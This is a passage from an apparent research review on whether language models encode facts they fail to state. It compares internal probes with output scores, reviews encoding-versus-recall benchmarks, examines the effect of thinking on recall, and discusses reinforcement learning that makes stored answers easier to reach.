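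Hidden knowledge is also hard to demonstrate because its definition requires the probe to beat every possible external score, and the study tried only three. A better external score could close the gap. Gekhman and colleagues argue that a single internal score is enough to demonstrate hidden knowledge, which is true as far as probes are concerned, since a better probe could only widen the gap.

Prompt design may affect P(True). Solved examples in the prompt improved it somewhat in Kadavath and colleagues' experiments, and the wording of the verdicts may matter too. Gekhman and colleagues had the models choose between "A" for correct and "B" for incorrect. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* tested a model with 4 billion parameters on judging whether conclusions followed from premises. When "B" stood for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, one ordering of the options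 gave the model's output scores an AUROC of 0.03, an almost perfectly reversed ranking. Gekhman and colleagues' pairing of "A" with correct is more natural, so the effect on P(True) may be much smaller.

That paper also argues more broadly against hidden knowledge. Its smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, answered "YES" to all 1,200 conclusions, half of which were invalid. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, but the difference between the model's logits for "YES" and "NO" achieved 0.887 without training. The probe's lead shrank from 0.076 for this model to 0.010 at 4 billion parameters and 0.008 at 8 billion. The smallest model mainly erred by shifting all its scores towards "YES", and moving the cut-off raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%.

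This fault can't explain the results on factual questions. Adding the same amount to every answer's score doesn't change how the answers rank, so it affects neither K nor the gap that Gekhman and colleagues measured. The logic tasks also supply the premises in the prompt, so they don't test whether a model can retrieve a stored fact. They do show that a model's stated verdict is a poor baseline for a probe and that the underlying logits are a much stronger one.

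A model may also rank the correct answer first without knowing it. Someone who can't name a book's author may still pick the right name from a list because the others seem wrong. Gekhman and colleagues tried to make this kind of elimination harder by excluding relations with few plausible answers and taking the wrong answers from the model's own samples, which are likely to seem plausible. They acknowledge that their definition leaves out related facts. For example, a model could rank Paris first as the capital of France without being tested on whether it also encodes that Paris is in France.

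### Evidence from other probes

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, found a similar gap with a simpler internal score. They averaged the hidden states of the correct options and of the wrong options from 50 multiple-choice questions, then measured how far an answer's hidden state lies along the difference between the two averages. The question-only probe of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also uses a difference of averages. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, choosing options by this score was correct 66.5% of the time for Gemma 2 2B, compared with 44.4% for choosing the most probable option. The score also did better for the other four models, which had 1 to 8 billion parameters.

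This is limited support for hidden knowledge. The comparison uses only the probability of each answer, and P(True) outperformed that score in all of Gekhman and colleagues' tests. A direction learned on ARC-Challenge also failed to transfer to TruthfulQA, so it may partly reflect features of ARC-Challenge. Armstrong and colleagues' paper also appears under the title *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, so they may since have changed their conclusion.

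### Encoding and recall without hidden states

*LUMOS* (2026) points out that studies of this gap rarely check what a model saw in training. Calderon and colleagues partly address this by testing models on passages from Wikipedia, which most developers include in their training data. Their method uses only the models' responses, so it also works on models whose weights are not public.

Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts with ten questions each. One fact is that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. For each question *q*, a model gives eight responses and an LLM grader labels them. The score for the question is:

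g(q) = correct responses / (correct + incorrect responses)

To test whether a model *encodes* a fact, Calderon and colleagues give it the Wikipedia passage up to the point where the answer appears. In one task the model continues the text, and in the other a question replaces the last sentence. The fact counts as encoded if g is above 0.5 on at least one of these tasks.

The test of whether the model knows the fact consists of four questions, asked without the passage. Two are in the usual direction, such as where Oasis first played, and two are reversed, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. The fact counts as known only if g is above 0.5 on all four.

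They test knowledge with and without *thinking* (generating intermediate text before the answer), but test encoding only without it. This gives five profiles.

| Profile | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | yes | yes | not required |
| Recall with thinking | yes | no | yes |
| Recall failure | yes | no | no |
| Encoding failure | no | no | no |
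| Inference without encoding | no | no | yes |

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models and collected more than 4 million responses. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95–98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall 25–33% according to the paper's introduction, or 26–34% according to its results section. With thinking, they failed to recall 11–12%. In the smaller Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, and recall failures made up a growing share of the remaining errors.

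The difference between encoding a fact and recalling it is clearest for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed. Without thinking, it could recall 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most-viewed pages but only 63.3% of those from the least-viewed.

GPT-5 also recalled fewer encoded facts when questions were reversed, 74% compared with 82.9% for direct questions. When the models could choose from four options, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones. The models could therefore recognise answers they failed to produce, which resembles the gap between ranking and generating answers in Gekhman and colleagues' results.

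### How much of the recall gap comes from the definitions?

A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tasks, and as known only if it passes all four of the others. These different thresholds alone create a gap between the two rates, even if all six tasks are equally hard. If a model passed each task 90% of the time, independently of the others, 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the facts would count as encoded but only 0.9⁴ = 66% as known. These figures are close to those for the strongest models.

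In practice, results for the same fact are not independent, so the example overstates the effect. Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between phrasings, and GPT-5 still failed to recall 17% of encoded facts on questions asked in the direct direction. The recall problem is therefore real, but the reported figure of a quarter to a third depends partly on the strict definition of knowing.

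The encoding test may also count facts that a model has not encoded, because a capable model might infer the missing answers from the passages, whose median length is 100 words. The researchers removed facts that seemed guessable, but a direct check would be to test the model on passages about events after its training ended, where any success would have to come from inference.

Calderon and colleagues suggest that apparent hidden knowledge may be recall that depends on context, so the right prompt would elicit the fact. If so, some of the knowledge that Gekhman and colleagues found in hidden states is not hidden by their definition, because a score computed with a better prompt would also reveal it.

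### What thinking recovers

For models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, and only 5–20% of those that weren't encoded. The facts don't need several steps of reasoning, so Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps a model retrieve what it has stored. Responses to the same question also became more consistently correct, which counts against the idea that thinking works by producing more varied guesses.

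Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, also found that reasoning lets models reach answers to simple factual questions that they practically couldn't reach otherwise. However, a model that invents facts while reasoning is more likely to give a wrong final answer. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested four reasoning models on TriviaQA and Natural Questions and concluded that the models don't do their best reasoning for recall unless a prompt or further training encourages it.

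By contrast, *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* found that five open models, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, each lacked 67–93% of the tested facts in both Arabic and English. It asked about 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia and counted a fact as unknown if fewer than two of eight responses were correct. Thinking helped little. For Gemma 4 12B, it raised the share of known facts from 6.5% to 9.0% in Arabic and from 10.0% to 11.7% in English.

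The paper attributes most of these failures to missing knowledge, because for 91–98% of the unknown facts the model never gave a correct answer in eight samples. Eight samples are too few to establish this, since a correct answer with a probability of 5% would be absent from all eight about two-thirds of the time. The labels also come from string matching, and most of the errors found in the paper's own checks were correct answers marked wrong.

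The results are nevertheless compatible with those of Calderon and colleagues. Many of the Arabic facts are obscure and local, and the models are weaker than GPT-5, so they may lack far more of the facts. Giving the models the original passages with the answers cut off would help distinguish facts they do not encode from facts they encode but cannot access.

### Training a model to recall

If a fact is stored but hard to reach, training might make it easier to reach without teaching it again. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested this with reinforcement learning. They had models give short answers without reasoning and rewarded the answers that an LLM grader marked correct. They removed every test question about the same fact as a training question, so the models could not learn the test answers from the training questions.

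The table shows accuracy with greedy decoding before and after training.

| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% → 69.9% | 30.2% → 46.4% | 23.5% → 31.4% | 5.4% → 4.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 54.9% → 65.9% | 22.8% → 36.9% | 21.1% → 27.5% | 3.6% → 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.4% → 59.9% | 21.4% → 34.1% | 17.0% → 22.3% | 4.2% → 3.9% |

The average relative gain was about 27% over all four datasets, or about 36% without SimpleQA. Qwen2.5 72B also improved on Natural Questions, from 34.6% to 49.6%. Majority voting over 32 samples from the untrained models helped only slightly, and ordinary supervised training improved results on Natural Questions much less.

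To see where the gains came from, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers per test question from each model before training, then looked at the questions that greedy decoding had got wrong. On Natural Questions, training corrected about 84% of these when at least 65 sampled answers had been right, about 52% when 9 to 16 had been right, and 6–13% when none had been right.

With one or two samples, the trained models found a correct answer about as often as the untrained models did with 16 or 32. With 256 samples, the difference had mostly disappeared. Training therefore seems to have taken correct answers that the models rarely produced and made them the most likely outputs.

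Questions that a model had never answered correctly in 128 samples were also the most useful for training. They made up about 18% of the training data, but training on them alone achieved 83% of the gain from training on all the data. The model still produced some correct answers in its many attempts during training, and rewarding those answers made them more common. This process probably reaches its limit on SimpleQA, where correct answers may be too rare for training to reinforce.

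The 6–13% is consistent with Gekhman and colleagues' finding that models encode some answers they practically never generate. Their 7.2% is a share of all questions, or about 13% of the questions with no correct sample. The two methods have different weaknesses, so their rough agreement is more informative than either figure alone. But training may also have reduced refusals or encouraged guessing, and a few corrected answers could be lucky guesses.

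Some of the measured gain may come from grading errors. Yang and colleagues compared their grader with human judgments on 200 answers, and agreement rose from 89% before the model was trained to 95% afterwards. Every disagreement was a correct answer that the grader had marked wrong. If the sample is representative, about 6 points of the apparent improvement therefore come from answers becoming easier to grade. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, but the gains of 13 to 16 points on Natural Questions are too large for this effect to explain fully.

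The choice of label mattered even more during training. When Yang and colleagues rewarded only exact matches, Llama's accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 30.2% to 32.1%. It rose to 46.4% when the grader assigned the rewards. Exact match gave no reward for correct answers worded differently from the reference, so the training had far fewer successes to reinforce.
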